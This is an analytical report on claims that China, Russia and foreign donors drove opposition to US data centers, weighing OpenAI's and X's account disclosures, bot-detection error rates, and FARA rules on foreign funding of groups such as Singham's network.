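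One of the accounts was a Philippine culture page with more than 200,000 followers. Graphika still could not determine whether someone had hijacked it or its owner had sold it, according to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026).

Investigators also have to decide whether to publish. Pamment and Smith note that companies consider their access to markets and the risk of hostile regulation, while governments consider diplomacy. In 2020 the EU's diplomatic service reportedly softened a report on Covid-19 disinformation after pressure from Beijing. The lack of a public accusation is therefore weak evidence that no operation took place.

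### Who can see what

No single investigator sees all of this evidence.

| Holder | What it can see | What that can establish | What it usually cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media platform | Logins, devices, links between accounts, closed groups | That one team runs many accounts, and roughly where | Who pays the team, or what it does elsewhere |
| AI company | Prompts, uploaded files, generated text and images | What users wanted to produce, and sometimes why | Much of what happened after they posted it |
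| Outside researcher | Public posts on many platforms, website and company records | Shared behavior, language and history | The location of the operators, if they hide it well |
| Intelligence agency | Intercepted messages, informants, data obtained by warrant | Orders and payments | Much that it can publish without exposing its sources |

Pamment and Smith published their framework a few months before ChatGPT appeared, so they did not discuss AI companies. These companies have an unusual advantage, because someone who would never explain a covert campaign in public may explain it to a chatbot to get better drafts.

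Most outside research depends on the platforms. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 published reports on influence operations. Researchers made their own attribution in 19 reports, cited someone else's in 26, added evidence to someone else's in ten, and named nobody in four. Platforms tend to give selected researchers advance notice of an announcement but not the technical data behind it. In one case, Graphika said it could not verify a platform's claim that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Pamment and Smith add that researchers who rely on this access are unlikely to contradict the companies that grant it.

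Technical data has limits even for the platforms. Renée DiResta worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which analyzed networks that Twitter and other companies had removed. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* (2026), she explains that internet addresses and login patterns might convince Twitter that a network operated from China, but they did not always show who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it.

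### From an account to a government

An investigator may be sure of the country and have no idea of the employer. Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, distinguish four levels of precision:

- people based in a certain country;
- people associated with an organization, such as an army, who may or may not be carrying out its government's policy;
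- an organization that acts for a government, for example under a contract;
- particular people who work for that organization on the government's behalf.

They also borrow a scale of government involvement that Jason Healey designed for cyberattacks. A government can encourage an operation by others, shape it through informal support, coordinate it or order it. If officials repeat an operation's messages in public, that is some evidence of encouragement. To show that a government ordered the operation, an investigator normally needs private evidence, such as instructions or proof of control.

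The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, uses another scale to grade media outlets and online channels. Its third threat report, presented in *Inside the infrastructure of Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference (FIMI) operations*, sets out four grades. The first is official state channels, such as an embassy's account, and the second is state-controlled outlets, such as CGTN. The third is state-linked channels, which hide their connection to a government. The fourth is state-aligned channels, which consistently support a government's line although nobody has found a connection.

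The EEAS attributes the first three grades to a state but not necessarily the fourth, according to EUvsDisinfo, its project on disinformation. A website could be state-aligned without anyone in the Chinese government knowing about it. In its fourth report, from March 2026, the EEAS attributed 29 percent of the incidents it recorded to Russia, 6 percent to China and the other 65 percent to neither, according to a summary by the Social Science Research Council.

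The wording of a judgment also matters. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) takes its definitions of high, moderate and low confidence from a 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran. High confidence generally means that the information is good or that the question allows a solid judgment, though the judgment may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but not good or corroborated enough for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated.

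Confidence in this sense describes the evidence, while words such as "likely" describe the conclusion, so an analyst can have high confidence that something is unlikely. American intelligence standards define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent. Other organizations combine confidence and likelihood. Smith and colleagues compared frameworks and found two that define "high confidence" as 60 to 79 points out of 100, though many readers would take the phrase to mean something closer to certainty.

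### The data center accounts

OpenAI's June 2026 report is the most detailed public account of covert Chinese activity in the AI debate. OpenAI called the first group of users in the report the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. They were active from late 2025 to early 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign to turn Americans against data* (2026).

| Indicator | What it supports | What it leaves open |
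|---|---|---|
| Users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in English and Chinese | Chinese speakers were writing for foreign and Chinese audiences | People in Singapore and emigrants elsewhere also use Simplified Chinese |
| They connected through VPNs | They may have been in China, where OpenAI does not offer its models | People in many countries use VPNs |
| They had ChatGPT draft and edit work reports, and uploaded a report on their aims and strategy | They were a team with an employer | OpenAI did not name the employer |
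| They asked for insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", and other commentators | They worked on Chinese state priorities | A client may have ordered this work but not the data center posts |
| ChatGPT's text and images appeared on X | The same operation used both services | Nobody outside it knows who chose the subject |

OpenAI infers from these signs that the operators likely worked for a private company with provincial-level government clients. It does not say which sign pointed to those clients. The work reports are the most probable source, since neither VPN use nor language could reveal a firm's customers.

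The requests about dissidents are the best evidence of a political purpose. A spammer seeking advertising money might well make comic strips about electricity bills, but would have little reason to insult Teacher Li. (ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him.) The operators also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. They wanted to use these personas to encourage a former Chinese police officer living there to criticize American policy.

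OpenAI described the posts about data centers as activity "consistent with a commercial ecosystem that supports Party-state priorities", but did not say that a government office had ordered them. This is close to the third of the four levels described by Smith and colleagues, an organization that acts for a government, but OpenAI did not name the organization or identify a contract for this job.

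The data center posts have at least two other possible explanations. The firm may have chosen the subject itself to impress its clients. Or the posts may have helped build up the accounts, since one of the work reports recommended starting new accounts with material on daily life and current affairs. In either case, the operators would still have deceived Americans about who they were, but no official would have chosen data centers as a target.

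### The tariff accounts

OpenAI named the second group "Tech and Tariffs". Its users also wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs.

| Indicator | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Users asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioners, police incidents and crowds in Shanghai | They worked for, or with, China's public security system | Which office, and whether as employees or contractors |
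| One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated posters, and asked for content that would benefit China | The posting was organized and had a national purpose | Who gave the instructions |
| They wanted cartoons that showed Trump but never Xi Jinping | They were careful about Chinese political limits | Any cautious Chinese user might do the same |
| They asked for a design for a system to monitor "key persons" online | They had an interest in surveillance | Whether anyone had commissioned such a system |
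| An account that posted one of their cartoons also shared images of the Philippine president that an earlier Chinese operation had used | There may be a link between the two operations | OpenAI considers this insufficient |

The police vocabulary is striking because few private citizens need an assessment of petitioners. But OpenAI said only that the operators were likely supporting activities aligned with the interests of the Communist Party, and did not say who employed them.

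OpenAI's claim about its own critics requires an extra inference, because the X accounts that invented a ChatGPT data breach did not appear to have posted text from its models. With no prompts to examine, the company relied on the accounts' public behavior. Some of them reposted a message that the tariff group had written with ChatGPT. Another time, accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

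This makes a common operator plausible. But the conclusion that people in China ran the data-breach accounts requires both that the tariff group came from China and that the two groups belonged to one network. OpenAI called each of these "likely". If each had a 70 percent probability and they were independent, the chance that both were true would be 49 percent. The real figures may be much higher, but the conclusion is still less certain than either judgment alone.

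OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation has spread.

### X's 200 accounts

X published far less than OpenAI. In its August statement, quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, X said the 200 accounts were posting "in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate" on AI and energy. It included a few screenshots and did not call any of the posts false.

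The 200 accounts were 0.1 percent of the 200,000 in the suspected Chinese bot farm X found. X did not say what the other accounts posted, who ran any of the accounts, or what linked them to China. DiResta asks whether the 200 were a dedicated campaign or one theme in a large spam operation, and notes that politicians were already speaking as if all 200,000 had posted against data centers. X also did not make clear what it would do about the farm, and did not reply to Axios's request for comment.

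The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, citing Business Insider, describes how Darren Linvill of Clemson University looked for the accounts. Clemson keeps data from accounts that X has suspended, and Linvill searched it for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. The search returned 90 posts, all from January, and Linvill identified at least 59 of the accounts. None had any engagement, probably because X had suspended them before they could gain followers.

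A search for one hashtag would miss accounts that never used it, so it cannot show what the remaining accounts did. It did show that some of the posts in X's announcement had already appeared in OpenAI's June report, which X had not mentioned. Linvill called the two sets "very, very clearly connected". The posts that appeared in both were seven months old by late August, when X presented them as the result of its own investigation.

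### Alethea's three layers

Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) covers many more kinds of activity, from January to June. It first says that the local opposition is real and that foreign states did not create it. It then describes "coordinated campaigns" from Russia, China and, to a lesser extent, Iran, in three layers.

The top layer is open state media. Alethea counted roughly 700 mentions in Chinese, Russian and Iranian outlets, or about four a day. It describes these in one place as mentions in outlets pushing narratives against data centers, and in another as mentions of data centers. If the second description is right, the total includes neutral news. Four mentions a day is also low for the national media of three countries in a year when data centers were major news, and Alethea gives no comparison with other outlets or subjects.

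The second layer is covert. Its clearest examples come from Storm-1516, a Russian operation that used imitations of the technology sites TechCrunch and Gizmodo to publish invented stories about a data center in Armenia. One story warned of a magnitude-7.4 earthquake within 35 days. These stories show that Russian operators will lie about a data center, but they aren't evidence that the operators told those lies about an American one. The other example is Rybar, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel, which did criticize the American construction boom.

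The third layer consists of cheap AI-generated content, including Facebook groups with names like "Life in Oklahoma" run from Bangladesh. These groups mislead readers about where they come from, but 404 Media, which found hundreds of similar pages with pictures adapted to each state, attributes them to spammers who follow whatever Americans are worried about. Graphika told WIRED that the Bangladeshi pages it had seen might exist only to make money. Alethea presents no evidence that a government pays for them. On the EEAS grading, they would be state-aligned at most, and probably not even that.

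In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (2026), Grayson Richards accepts that the posts are real but objects to putting them all in one category. Richards points out that pro-Russian accounts were reposting thermal images that the American broadcaster PBS had already aired, and that Chinese outlets were repeating concerns about household bills that Reuters, the Brookings Institution and the New York Times had published first. Much of this material was also meant for readers outside the United States. Richards argues that when an analysis groups such articles with forged news sites, suspicion of the forgeries spreads to everything else.

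Alethea did not dispute that most of the content was genuine. It replied that foreign actors often don't invent falsehoods, probably because they have realized they don't need to. It also told Richards, "The analysis does not attempt to measure impact. To suggest so would be dishonest." That fairly describes its individual findings, but it fits less well with Alethea's statement that data centers are the first industry where the foreign "playbook has fully played out", or with its warning of stalled permits and abandoned projects.

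Richards is right about the grouping. Accurate posts can still come from disguised authors, as the data center accounts showed, but most of Alethea's state media items involved no disguise. Alethea explains in its methodology note that "coordinated" reflects its own assessment of seeding and amplification patterns. The note does not list the patterns or give a confidence level for each case.

### What the companies stand to gain

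X's owner, Elon Musk, shares OpenAI's interest in data centers, because his AI businesses run on them. Alethea has an interest in describing the threat as large, because it advertises this research as helping organizations that face public pushback. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had seen on Chinese data center propaganda came from a big technology company with a "vested interest", according to The Next Web.

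An interest of this kind is more likely to affect what companies publish and how they describe it than to make them invent accounts. Linvill found the posts in Clemson's own archive, so OpenAI and X did not invent them. But outsiders can't check the prompts and work reports in the same way, because OpenAI quoted or described only parts of them, so they have to trust OpenAI's claim about provincial clients.

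A reader should also avoid counting one operation three times. X's disclosure includes some of the same posts as OpenAI's, and Alethea's evidence of covert Chinese activity includes a comic strip that Chinese users made with ChatGPT. The three disclosures agree about this activity partly because they describe the same people.

### Why detectors accuse the wrong people

OpenAI began with a few suspicious users and read what they had typed. Many claims about bots instead begin with software that scans a whole debate for accounts that look fake. Even good software can mislabel many real accounts as fake, because most accounts in a debate are real.

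Suppose a million accounts discuss data centers and 200 of them are fake. A detector catches 90 percent of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the real ones, so it flags 180 fake accounts and 9,998 real ones. The company selling the detector could truthfully advertise it as 99 percent accurate, even though only about 1.8 percent of the 10,178 accounts it flags are fake.

The detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 5,500 real accounts for even half of the accounts it flags to be fake. Starting with a smaller group is usually easier, and this is one advantage of Linvill's method. If 1,000 accounts had used the same obscure hashtag and 200 of them were fake, the original detector would flag 180 fake accounts and eight real ones, so 96 percent of the flagged accounts would be fake.

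A second test also helps if it is independent of the first. If another detector with the same error rates checked the 10,178 flagged accounts, it would flag 162 fakes and about 100 real people, so 62 percent of the final list would be fake. But two tests that both look for people who post constantly about data centers would flag many of the same retirees and activists, so the second would add very little.

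Hamilton 68 is the best-known example of a list that people trusted too much. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund in Washington, launched the website in August 2017. The site showed which topics about 600 Twitter accounts were promoting and linked those accounts to Russian influence, but it kept their names secret. Journalists cited it in many stories about "Russian bots".

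Twitter's staff worked out which accounts were on the list, and Matt Taibbi published some of their internal emails in January 2023. The staff had counted 644 accounts, only 36 of them registered in Russia, and many of the others belonged to ordinary people in the United States and elsewhere. A Russian operator could sign up from another country, but the staff had also looked at the accounts' behavior and did not think it was strongly Russian. The Alliance replied that it had always said some of the accounts belonged to people who merely echoed Russian themes, and that journalists had ignored this.

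In the EEAS's terms, Hamilton 68 reported on state-controlled outlets and private citizens as one group, though the citizens were state-aligned at most. Its successor, launched in 2019, follows accounts that openly belong to officials and state media, so anyone can check the list.

A different failure occurred in Alabama, where Americans planted the evidence. During the 2017 Senate race between Republican Roy Moore and Democrat Doug Jones, journalists reported that thousands of accounts with Russian features had begun to follow Moore on Twitter. A year later, the New York Times obtained an internal report on a secret project in which Democratic-leaning technology experts claimed to have run an elaborate "false flag" operation to make people think a Russian botnet was supporting Moore.

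One participant, Jonathon Morgan, headed a cybersecurity company and had helped develop Hamilton 68. He told the Times that he did not recall the botnet trick and that others had written the report. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder whose money had funded the project, apologized and said he had not known about it.

The Alabama case shows why names, alphabets and apparent motives are weak evidence of who runs an account, since they are easy to fake. Nothing suggests that anyone planted the 2026 data center accounts in this way. A forger would have had to maintain a false record in ChatGPT of Chinese work reports and attacks on dissidents, where journalists were unlikely to see it.

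Outside events sometimes make it possible to test claims about bots. In October 2026, social media users claimed that strikes on the data centers of Yandex, a Russian technology company, had silenced Russian bots that supported the German party AfD, Britain's Reform UK and Trump's MAGA movement. If they were right, online activity supporting these movements should have dropped. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable decline. The viral claim therefore failed the test, though Russia may still run such accounts from other servers.

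### Who is left to check

For several years American platforms let outsiders examine at least some of their findings. In October 2022 Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks that it had linked to China and Iran and removed before the midterm elections. Within a week the Stanford Internet Observatory and the Atlantic Council's research lab published their own analysis, which covered the limits of Twitter's attribution. The Stanford group published more than 70 studies of this kind between 2019 and 2024, according to DiResta.

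Much of this system has since disappeared:

- In mid-2024 Stanford wound down most of the Observatory's work. DiResta blames political pressure, while Stanford pointed to the end of the group's founding grants.
- In December 2024 Congress let the authority of the State Department's Global Engagement Center expire. The center had tracked foreign propaganda, and the department closed its smaller successor in April 2025.
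- In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency put employees who had worked on election disinformation on leave in the same month.
- In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced that she would dismantle the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated assessments by the intelligence agencies, and move its core functions elsewhere.

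Smith and colleagues report that platforms further restricted outside researchers' access to data in 2024 and 2025, which made open investigations harder. By early 2024, X had largely withdrawn from arrangements for sharing information about influence networks with other companies. The Stanford group later found that dozens of accounts Meta had identified were still active on X, including 81 linked to China.

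The officials and politicians behind the government cuts argued that such offices had helped censor Americans. DiResta disputes this for the Global Engagement Center's work on the 2020 election. The center sent a Stanford-led partnership 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The partnership thought nine were worth passing to a platform, and none of the 15 included a request to censor anything. DiResta helped run that partnership and is defending its record, but the documents are public.

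These closures directly affect the data center dispute. When House Republicans asked the FBI in June 2026 for a briefing on foreign campaigns, the bureau had been without its specialist task force for 16 months. Its counterintelligence agents can still investigate, and the intelligence agencies still collect information abroad, but fewer people now have the job of turning those findings into public assessments.

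Some capacity to trace accounts remains outside government. Clemson keeps its archive, Graphika still publishes investigations, and OpenAI and Microsoft employ their own analysts. The State Department may be rebuilding a little of what it closed. Shortly before DiResta wrote, one of the department's contractors advertised for researchers who could analyze foreign propaganda and map bot networks.

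A much simpler remedy for the 200 accounts on X would be for the company to give their names and posts to independent researchers, as Twitter did with the six networks in 2022.

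## Following foreign money in the campaign against data centers

American nonprofits such as the Sierra Club have named directors, offices and tax filings, so the charge against them differs from the one against anonymous accounts on X. Critics say foreigners fund these groups and perhaps tell them what to do. Lyman makes this charge most fully in a May 2026 paper for the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which traces money from an American businessman in Shanghai and from foundations set up by rich Europeans.

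### Money, agreement and direction

A group may take foreign money, agree with a foreign state or follow its instructions, and it can do any of these without the others. Most of the marchers in Bonn in 1981 agreed with Moscow about the missiles but took no money or instructions from it. Generals for Peace took East German money but perhaps no instructions. Two Belgian peace groups took both money and instructions from their country's Communist Party.

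A donor directs a group only if it gives the group instructions. Money makes this more likely, because a group that depends on one donor will find it hard to refuse a request. Money can also influence a group when the donor asks for nothing, since the group's leader may drop a subject that would annoy the donor. But donors mostly pick groups that already agree with them, so we would expect a grant to be followed by a campaign the donor likes whether or not the donor gave instructions.

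### FARA's legal test

FARA draws its line in roughly the same place. Someone has to register if all of the following are true:

- There is a foreign principal. This can be a foreign government or party, but also a foundation, company or individual abroad, including an American citizen who has settled in another country.
- The person is the principal's agent, which includes anyone who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of the principal. Instructions can also come through an intermediary whom the principal supervises or largely finances.
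- The agent does certain kinds of work for the principal inside the United States, such as trying to change public opinion on policy, doing publicity, handing out money or lobbying officials.
- No exemption applies. There are exemptions for diplomats, for ordinary trade, for purely academic, scientific or religious work, and for activities that do not mainly serve a foreign interest. People who register under the domestic lobbying law are usually exempt too, unless a foreign government or party is the main beneficiary.

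Disputes are often about agency, because "request" could cover almost any appeal for help. A federal appeals court narrowed the word in 1982, in a case against the Irish Northern Aid Committee, which raised money in the United States for republicans in Northern Ireland. The court placed a request between a command and a plea, and looked at whether the principal had singled out particular people and asked them for something specific. The committee lost and had to name the Irish Republican Army as its principal. In 2020 the Justice Department said it also considers whether the principal paid or pressured the person, and whether the person already held the view.

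A contract can settle whether a company must register as a foreign agent. In 2019 a federal judge ruled that a Florida company had to register because it had sold radio airtime to a Russian state news agency and promised to broadcast the agency's programs unaltered.

Section 951, the criminal law on agents of foreign governments, has a stricter test for who counts as an agent. In a 2021 case about lobbying for Turkey, a federal appeals court held that the person must agree to operate under the foreign government's direction or control, and that acting in parallel with the government or sharing its goals is not enough.

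Under FARA, a group funded entirely from abroad is therefore not a foreign agent if it chooses its own campaigns. But a group could break the law by failing to register as the agent of a Swiss foundation, so a FARA violation would not by itself show that China had directed anyone.

### Singham's money

Neville Roy Singham founded the IT consultancy Thoughtworks and sold it in 2017 for $785 million. Lynch and Jacobs (2026) write in *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated* that he moved his business operations to Shanghai around the same time and began funding nonprofits and think tanks around the world. According to a Fox News review cited by Lyman, he gave six American nonprofits about $278 million between 2017 and 2023. More than $167 million of this went to the People's Support Foundation and more than $68 million to the Justice and Education Fund, according to Masley. More than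 $22 million went to the People's Forum, a New York group that hosts workshops and leads protests. Neither Lyman nor Masley gives a figure for work on data centers.

The gifts total about 35 percent of Thoughtworks' sale price. If Singham kept a large part of the proceeds, he could have funded all the gifts himself, so their size is not evidence of a Chinese subsidy.

The New York Times found in August 2023 that the network's groups shared staff and offices, cross-posted one another's material hundreds of times, and interviewed one another's representatives without disclosing their ties. Singham worked from a Shanghai office that he shared with a Chinese media company. Shortly before the story ran, he attended a Communist Party workshop on promoting the party abroad.

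The cross-posting and shared staff are good evidence that the groups act together, but they might well do so because one man with strong opinions funds them all, whether or not anyone in Beijing is involved. The office and the workshop make direction from Beijing more plausible, because they put Singham in contact with people whose job is to promote the Chinese government's message. Still, the published findings include no instructions from Beijing, and the investigation came out well before data centers became a national dispute.

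Lynch and Jacobs report that the antiwar group Code Pink used to criticize Beijing's human rights record but softened its stance after Singham began funding up to a quarter of its operation. The money may have caused this change without anyone ordering it, but Singham's marriage to Code Pink co-founder Jodie Evans could explain it equally well.

### The replies and the investigations

Singham told the Times that he took no orders from any government or party and was guided by his own beliefs. He and Evans also deny receiving Chinese government funds, according to *Watchdog asks IRS to probe tax-exempt status of NGO* (Short, 2026). They would presumably deny it whether or not it was true. The People's Forum's answer is slightly more informative because it shows that the group was not hiding its donor by December 2021, well before the Times story. That month, it publicly defended taking money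 from "a Marxist comrade" who had given away most of his wealth. Its director, Manolo De Los Santos, told Sundaram (2026), in *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*, that a congressional inquiry into the group was a "witch hunt".

Lyman wrongly writes that money Singham sent to related outlets in India was "judicially identified" as coming from the Chinese state. His source is a 2024 charge sheet in which the Delhi police called the Chinese government the network's "ultimate paymaster". A charge sheet contains what the police allege, not what a court has found. Senator Cotton then told the Justice Department in a June letter that "various investigations have found" the same thing.

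Lyman also argues that the legal threshold for treating the network as foreign agents "has been met in public reporting". That is an overstatement if the principal is the Chinese government, because nobody has published a request from Beijing to any of these groups. But Singham, an American who lives in Shanghai, may himself count as a foreign principal under FARA, and evidence that he runs the groups would then matter a great deal. A prosecutor would still need evidence of specific requests and would have to overcome the exemptions. A successful case would show that an American Marxist living abroad was directing Marxists in the US, which is much less than Lyman claims about "CCP state media" and its plans.

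When Lyman wrote in May, no group in the network had faced a FARA charge or lost its tax exemption. He attributed this to a policy choice rather than weak evidence. He may be partly right, because in February 2025 Attorney General Bondi told prosecutors to reserve criminal FARA charges for conduct resembling traditional espionage.

Crozier (2026), in *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation*, reported in late June that a grand jury was investigating Singham. According to Lynch and Jacobs, the New York investigation started with FARA and then expanded to taxes, including whether Singham had lied on the nonprofits' tax forms. A tax conviction would provide little evidence about whether Beijing was involved.

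In November the New York Times obtained a memo from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about at least four criminal investigations of left-wing groups. Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026) quotes the newspaper's warning that the pages it saw do not identify the subjects. Walker's *The IRS has launched at least 4 criminal probes into left-wing groups* (2026) adds that the memo does not give the reasons for the investigations either. The memo does describe IRS officials reviewing the payment records of people who protested outside an immigration jail. Nobody outside the government can say whether any of the investigations involves a Singham group or data centers. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of charges against Singham or his groups, or of any of the groups losing its tax exemption.

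### The network's work on data centers

Most of the older material that Lyman cites concerns chips. In April 2023, for example, Singham's think tank, Tricontinental, opened a newsletter about semiconductors by quoting a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson. The material on data centers is recent. *Liberation News*, the paper of the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), has covered them since at least July 2025. In January 2026, Code Pink attacked two of Meta's data center projects, in Louisiana and Wyoming, and linked them to a "new Cold War on China". According to Masley, local opponents had already blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects by mid-2025, so the network joined a fight that others had started.

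Lyman also finds it significant that two of the network's outlets published articles on AI on March 27, 2026, one about American chip bans and the other about AI in the war on Iran. Two articles on different subjects are weak evidence that the outlets coordinated them, though sister outlets do plan things together. Even if they did, the planning would be Singham's rather than Beijing's.

The institute's second report, from June, is better. It examines 21 local campaigns in 14 states in which PSL members knocked on doors, gathered signatures or spoke at council meetings. According to the institute, the results include ten local moratoriums, one permanent ban, four rejected or withdrawn projects, and $23.6 billion in delayed or blocked investment. The institute also describes American opposition as "real and mostly homegrown".

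Masley checked some of these cases and accepts one as clear, in Prince George's County, Maryland. The PSL chapter there led the campaign, trained residents to canvass and ran a petition that gathered 20,000 signatures. The county executive then paused data center permits. In DeForest, Wisconsin, a residents' group led the campaign and the PSL only supported it. The institute also counts Tucson's rejection of a $3.6 billion project, but the developer moved the project to land outside the city and is going ahead with it.

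The PSL's link to Singham's money is weaker than its link to the campaigns. The party's leaders overlap heavily with the executives of his nonprofits, but the report does not show that he funds the party, which was founded in 2004. One of the report's main sources is James "Fergie" Chambers, a wealthy activist who used to organize alongside Singham. Chambers says that the PSL wholly controls the People's Forum and another Singham-funded group, BreakThrough News. If he is right, the party directs these groups, and Singham may be funding a movement that would do much the same without him.

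### The Swiss and British foundations

Lyman writes that charities with foreign ties have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy, and that a "significant portion" now goes to the groups driving the campaign against data centers. This figure, his largest, is unrelated to Singham.

The two main donors are Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire, and the Oak Foundation in Geneva, which the British businessman Alan Parker founded. Neither Switzerland nor Britain is a rival state, and no one has shown that either donor is an agent of its government. American law bars foreign citizens from giving to candidates but lets them give to charities. Wyss has lived in Wyoming for decades and gives through American foundations, so he and those foundations probably do not count as foreign principals under FARA. Oak would count as one because it is based abroad.

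The $2 billion figure comes from Americans for Public Trust, a conservative watchdog group, and covers about ten years of grants to hundreds of organizations for climate, conservation, health and other causes. Masley reports that the group later revised its total up to more than $2.65 billion, so Lyman's figure is not inflated. The group's director told Congress that Oak alone gave over $750 million to more than 150 American groups (Sutherland 2026).

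Much of this money had no connection to data center disputes. According to the pro-energy group Power the Future, nineteen Republican attorneys general asked the Justice Department to investigate the recipients of nearly $2 billion from five European foundations, including Oak but not Wyss. A letter on the Nebraska Attorney General's website lists the thirteen largest recipients, which received almost exactly $1 billion in total. The ClimateWorks Foundation received $344 million and Energy Foundation China $88 million. None of the thirteen is among the data center opponents named in the next set of figures.

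The American Energy Institute reported in April 2026 that 12 groups opposing data centers had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. The Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* gives enough detail to check the total.

| Donor | Based in | Total | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Foundation | Switzerland | $18.4 million | 350.org, Global Alliance for Incinerator Alternatives, Oil Change International, New York Communities for Change |
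| Hansjörg Wyss | United States (Swiss citizen) | $14.0 million | Indivisible Project, Americans for Financial Reform, Sierra Club, Greenpeace USA |
| KR Foundation | Denmark | about $3.5 million | Oil Change International, 350.org, Friends of the Earth |
| Quadrature Climate Foundation | Britain | about $3.2 million | John Muir Project, 350.org |
| Chris Hohn | Britain | $0.2 million | Extinction Rebellion |

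The total is about $39.3 million, so the American Energy Institute's sum is correct. The money went to the 11 groups in the table, all of which signed the December 2025 letter calling for a moratorium. They make up about 5 percent of the letter's signers.

The sum covers everything the donors gave these groups, for any purpose, and Masley found that most of the giving stretched over ten years or more. Spread evenly over ten years, it would come to about $360,000 per group per year, and for most of that time there was no campaign against data centers to fund. The sum is also only 1.5 percent of $2.65 billion. The true share could be higher, because large American funds pool some foreign money before passing it on to local groups. But Lyman offers no figure that would justify the word "significant".

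Jason Isaac, who heads the American Energy Institute, nevertheless told The Center Square that a "coordinated network" with $39 million in foreign funding was fueling the opposition. The Free Beacon categorized its article on the European donors under China. Michael Lucci, who runs a group that warns about Chinese influence, did distinguish between "direct enemies" such as China and "wrong-headed European leftists" in an interview with The Center Square.

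Lyman does link Oak to China in one way, through work Oak funded to make the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of building infrastructure abroad, less polluting. Masley traced one grant for this work, $1 million to ClimateWorks in 2018. Oak's environment program gave away $65 million the following year. The work was meant to get Chinese banks and ministries to stop financing coal plants, so any influence ran from a European foundation to Beijing.

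### The $1,255,000 grant

Lyman's "cleanest single chain" starts in 2024, when the Wyss Foundation gave $1,255,000 to the educational arm of Americans for Financial Reform. Americans for Financial Reform signed the coalition letter in December 2025, and the moratorium bill followed in March 2026.

Lyman cites no evidence that the grant was for work on AI. Americans for Financial Reform is a coalition that campaigns mainly for stricter bank rules, and it received about $4.4 million from Wyss in all. A Wyss Foundation spokeswoman told the Free Beacon that the foundation "was not involved" in the letter and that its grants to the signers were "unrelated".

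A defender of Lyman could reply that a grant for one purpose frees up money for another. That is true, but it is equally true of grants from all the group's other donors, and signing a letter costs almost nothing. The group would also have been only one of more than 230 signers.

Foreign foundations sometimes pay for particular campaigns. Sutherland's testimony lists grants by Denmark's KR Foundation, including almost $500,000 for "ending fossil fuel advertising" and over $300,000 to 350.org for "fossil fuel divestment campaigns". Such grants come much closer to a request in FARA's sense, because the foundation names both the group and the task. A grant for "opposing data center construction" would be comparable evidence, but Lyman, who had the donors' grant lists, doesn't report one.

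The lack of such grants is also relevant to Interior Secretary Burgum's account. Burgum says that climate activists moved on to data centers because they were losing the argument about climate. Masley agrees that climate groups took up the issue, but thinks they did so because they consider data centers bad for the climate. In both accounts the groups chose the issue themselves, which is hard to reconcile with Burgum's other claim that places that want data centers are being bombarded with "foreign-directed propaganda." Fortune (2026) pointed out that he offered no concrete evidence for that claim.

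### Are 107 days unusual?

Lyman correctly counted 107 days between the coalition's letter and the bill of March 25, 2026, but other legislation has been introduced faster. Young climate activists occupied Nancy Pelosi's office on November 13, 2018 to demand a Green New Deal, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a resolution for one 86 days later. Senators from both parties introduced a rail safety bill 26 days after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023. These two well-known examples are not a representative sample, but they show that a gap of 107 days needs no special explanation. Introducing a bill takes only a willing sponsor, and Sanders had himself called for a moratorium in December.

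Lyman is surely right that the letter was coordinated advocacy, since more than 230 organizations signed the same text, but lobbying coalitions exist to organize such letters. His claim requires foreign coordination, and there is little sign of it. Masley went through the signers and found two with loose ties to Singham's circle. One of them, the Institute for Policy Studies, listed Singham as a donor in 2015 and has Evans as a trustee. The bill would also ban exports of advanced computing hardware to countries without equivalent AI safeguards, which would include China, and a Chinese official with any say over the text would have removed that provision.

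### Records that would show direction

| Record | What it could show | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits' tax returns | Directors, totals, grants from one nonprofit to another | Yes, but public copies usually omit donors' names |
| Foundations' grant lists | Amount, year and sometimes purpose | Often |
| Grant proposals and agreements | Whether the donor asked for work on data centers | Rarely |
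| Contracts with foreign companies or agencies | Tasks, fees and control over content | None for these groups |
| Messages between donors, officials and staff | Requests, approvals and corrections | No |
| Singham's bank records | Whether Chinese state money reached him | No |

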